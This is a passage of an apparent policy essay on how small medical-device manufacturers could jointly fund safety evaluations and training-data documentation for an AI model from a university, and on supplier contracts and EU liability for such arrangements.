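Small manufacturers gain the most from sharing this work. A $300,000 assessment costs $30,000 per customer for a company that sells to ten hospitals, but $300 for one that sells to a thousand. Small companies are also less likely to have a lawyer who can negotiate with the supplier, or enough insurance for a large claim. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts specify who provides safety updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim. This is good advice for the assistant's maker if its supplier will negotiate, but the X-ray company has no contract to check.

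A shared evaluation of the university's network might be easier to fund than one of a commercial language model. The evaluator needs nobody's permission. Because the weights don't change, five devices could be enough to recoup the cost of a $400,000 evaluation, even if they reached the market over a decade. A group of manufacturers could pay for the evaluation, or a public laboratory could do it, but neither could recover records of the training data that the university never kept.

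If a member of the university group can still be reached, the manufacturers could pay for a few weeks of work to document the images properly. If ten companies split a $20,000 bill, each would pay $2,000, far less than any of them would spend on worst-case testing. In the EU they would need to word the agreement carefully, because the directive exempts only software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the payment looked like a price for the model, the university could become liable for it.
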